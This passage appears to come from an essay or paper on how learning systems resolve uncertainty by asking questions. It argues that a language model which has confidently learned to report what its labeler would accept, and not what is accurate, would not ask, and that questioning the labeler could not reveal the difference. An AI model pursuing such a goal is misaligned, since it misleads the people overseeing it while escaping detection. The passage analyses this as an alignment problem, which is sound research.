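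Both methods also take the list of features as given. In the earlier story example, a learner with no feature for talking animals would have no hypothesis about them, so its estimated regret could fall to zero while it remained wrong about every story with a talking animal.

A language model can represent far more differences than these robots can, so it is less likely to lack the feature. But it will ask about a difference only if it is uncertain about it. A model that has confidently learned to report what its labeler would accept won't ask. Even if it did ask that labeler whether a report was accurate, the answer would fit both that goal and the goal of reporting accurately.
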